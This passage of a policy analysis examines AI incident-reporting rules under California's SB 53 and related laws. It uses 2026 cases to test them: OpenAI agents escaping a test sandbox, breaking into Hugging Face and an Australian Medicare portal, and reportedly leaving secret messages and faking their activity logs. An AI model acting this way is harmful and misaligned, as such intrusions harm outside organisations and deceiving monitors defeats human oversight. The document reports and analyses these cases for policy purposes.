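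SB 53's whistleblower rules don't help with the foreign or retrained model, because neither developer is a frontier developer under the law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, and the AI Office has had an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. Someone working for the foreign developer could send the office a tip, but European law could do little to protect them if their employer found out.

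It is unclear how many people have used the Californian protection. The Attorney General must produce an anonymised report on employees' disclosures every year from 1 January 2027, so the first figures may come soon.

### Watching what appears in public

Officials can also find published models the same way everyone else does. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It didn't need an agreement with the company because anyone could download the weights.

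This is the most practical way to find the foreign open-weight model. Its files would show how many parameters it has. If 200 billion were active for each token and the developer said it had trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, the usual formula would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could then see that it should have received a notice. If the developer didn't publish the number of tokens, officials would have to estimate the compute from the model's performance, as Epoch AI does for some models.

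Finding the retrained model would be much harder. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, hosts millions of them, and most are harmless variations on a few originals. An agency could test the retrained versions that people download most, or those built on the most capable originals, but other people would already have copies of the models it tested.

For the two American models, watching releases gives no early warning, but it can reveal a missing report. If the start-up launched a frontier model without the required page on its website, a journalist or a rival could notice, but only if they knew that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, which the start-up might not have published.

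California may eventually make this easier. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, considering among other things whether outsiders can verify that a definition applies. The department could suggest adding a criterion that anyone can measure, such as a score on a public test, but this would bring back the problems of rules based on capability.

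### What an incident report covers

An incident report may be the first sign of an unreleased model. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has, according to National Law Review, so a company there can't wait until it finishes investigating to report. If lives are in imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority must be notified within 24 hours.

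The report can be very short. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, New York's form will ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California asks for the same four things, and a developer could provide them all without naming the model.

Few incidents qualify in the first place. SB 53 lists four kinds:

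- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour

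If a thief copied the weights of the large company's best model, the company would not have to report it under this definition unless somebody got hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and that New York and Illinois use the same definition. Officials would probably hear about harm on that scale even without a report.

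Both American developers have to report such incidents, though in California only the large company can be fined for failing to. The state laws don't require reports about the foreign or retrained model, because neither is a frontier model made by a frontier developer. The foreign developer would have to report a serious incident to the EU AI Office, but it seems unlikely to do so if it had never notified the office of its model.

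### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a network whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and got onto the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

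Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI said the attackers were its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but what it told them and when is not publicly known.

California received no report under its incident rule. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

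Snow may well be right about the law. Nobody was hurt, so only the clause on deception could apply. Contrary to KQED's report, the law does not exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. It excludes only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that this part of the definition was arguably met. They were less sure about deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the hardest part to show was that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

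Later in August, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes deception much easier to argue, but it became public more than two weeks after Snow spoke. Cal OES may have known more than the public did. If it didn't, it reached its view without some of the most relevant evidence. Arnold and Llerena foresaw that officials often wouldn't be able to tell whether an incident met the definition until they had the facts that a report is supposed to give them.

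They would require developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control, even if no harm resulted, and unexpected events that reveal advanced hacking or biological abilities. Officials could ask for details later, and less urgent incidents could wait for a regular report. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a reasonable concern for a small office, but a short notice about a model that has broken into another company seems worth the office's time.

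The public eventually got a lot of detail, but OpenAI decided how much. METR and Redwood Research investigated only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used older laws to find out more. He sent OpenAI a subpoena in September and sued it on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to his office, OpenAI had still not answered detailed questions about the incidents. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents". He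 wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

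### The Medicare portal in Australia

The technology company Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own. The Australian government did not notice when an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

An internal agent without the usual safeguards had been researching medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

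| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not documented the break-in | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI had documented it but not told Australia | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI's email sat unseen in an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| The news made its way to the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials | 11 to 19 September | About eight days |

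OpenAI found the incident while reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. It then emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for the public to report security flaws. The agency did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, and the public learned of the break-in more than a week later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, but he also said an investigation would look at why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

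Suppose Australia had a reporting law that covered this incident, and that OpenAI first knew about it on 12 August. The report would have been due on 15 August under New York's deadline, 26 days before the email, or on 27 August under California's, two weeks before it. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the break-in. Shortening that period would require a law that makes developers monitor their agents while they are working.

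In August, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That would probably cover both the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents. But only the company would learn what the monitoring found, so the amendment would also need to require it to pass the information on by a deadline.

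The law would also have to name the right recipient. If the Medicare incident had counted under SB 53, OpenAI would have reported it to Cal OES, and the law doesn't require Cal OES to tell Australia. A law could easily require developers to notify both the government and the organisation whose systems their model had entered. Developers should also send the notice somewhere people will read it immediately.

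Nobody can tell how many similar incidents remain unknown. Mission Local cites a September Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The independent experts who advise the European Commission have also raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews article.

### How often companies ignore disclosure duties

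The table at the start of this section assumes that developers do what the law requires. Experience with other disclosure laws suggests that many companies don't, at least when nobody is checking.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, it has required them to have each tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

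Some of the other 95% may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that their tool didn't influence hiring enough for the law to apply, a judgement it leaves largely to the employer. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

The city also had trouble telling whether companies were complying with the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer-protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

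Researchers could measure compliance much better for clinical trials. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of the trial's end. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre studied 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of the trials, and had posted any results, on time or late, for 64%. The FDA could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined any when the study appeared.

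The researchers could calculate these percentages because sponsors have to register a trial near its start, so anyone can see which results are missing. Local Law 144 has no list of the hiring tools employers use. SB 53 is more like Local Law 144 in this respect, since nobody publishes a list of frontier developers in California or of the models they are training. New York's public list of large developers won't help outsiders spot a late summary, because the summaries are confidential.

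These percentages are probably too pessimistic for the large company in the example. Only a few frontier developers are that large, and journalists, rivals and their own employees watch them closely. In the clinical-trial study, sponsors that ran many trials were much more likely to report on time than those that ran few. The start-up looks more like the sponsors that ran few trials. It may have no compliance staff and may not know that the law applies to it.

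### The first alleged breach of SB 53

Large companies can also fall short. In February 2026, just over a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) describes the case in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards for models with "high" cyber risk, for example to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex at that level, and the Midas Project said that the company had released the model without the safeguards.

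OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

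The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding appears to have followed. Bonta's lawsuit in November concerned the hacking incidents, and the news reports about it don't mention a claim under SB 53.

If the dispute reached a court, OpenAI's argument about ambiguity might help it with only part of the case. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The clause that penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework has no such exception. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and then whether the model could work on its own for long enough to need the safeguards.

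*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) had objected that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both the framework and a detailed report on GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI had kept the model for its own staff, the group would have had no report to compare with the framework.
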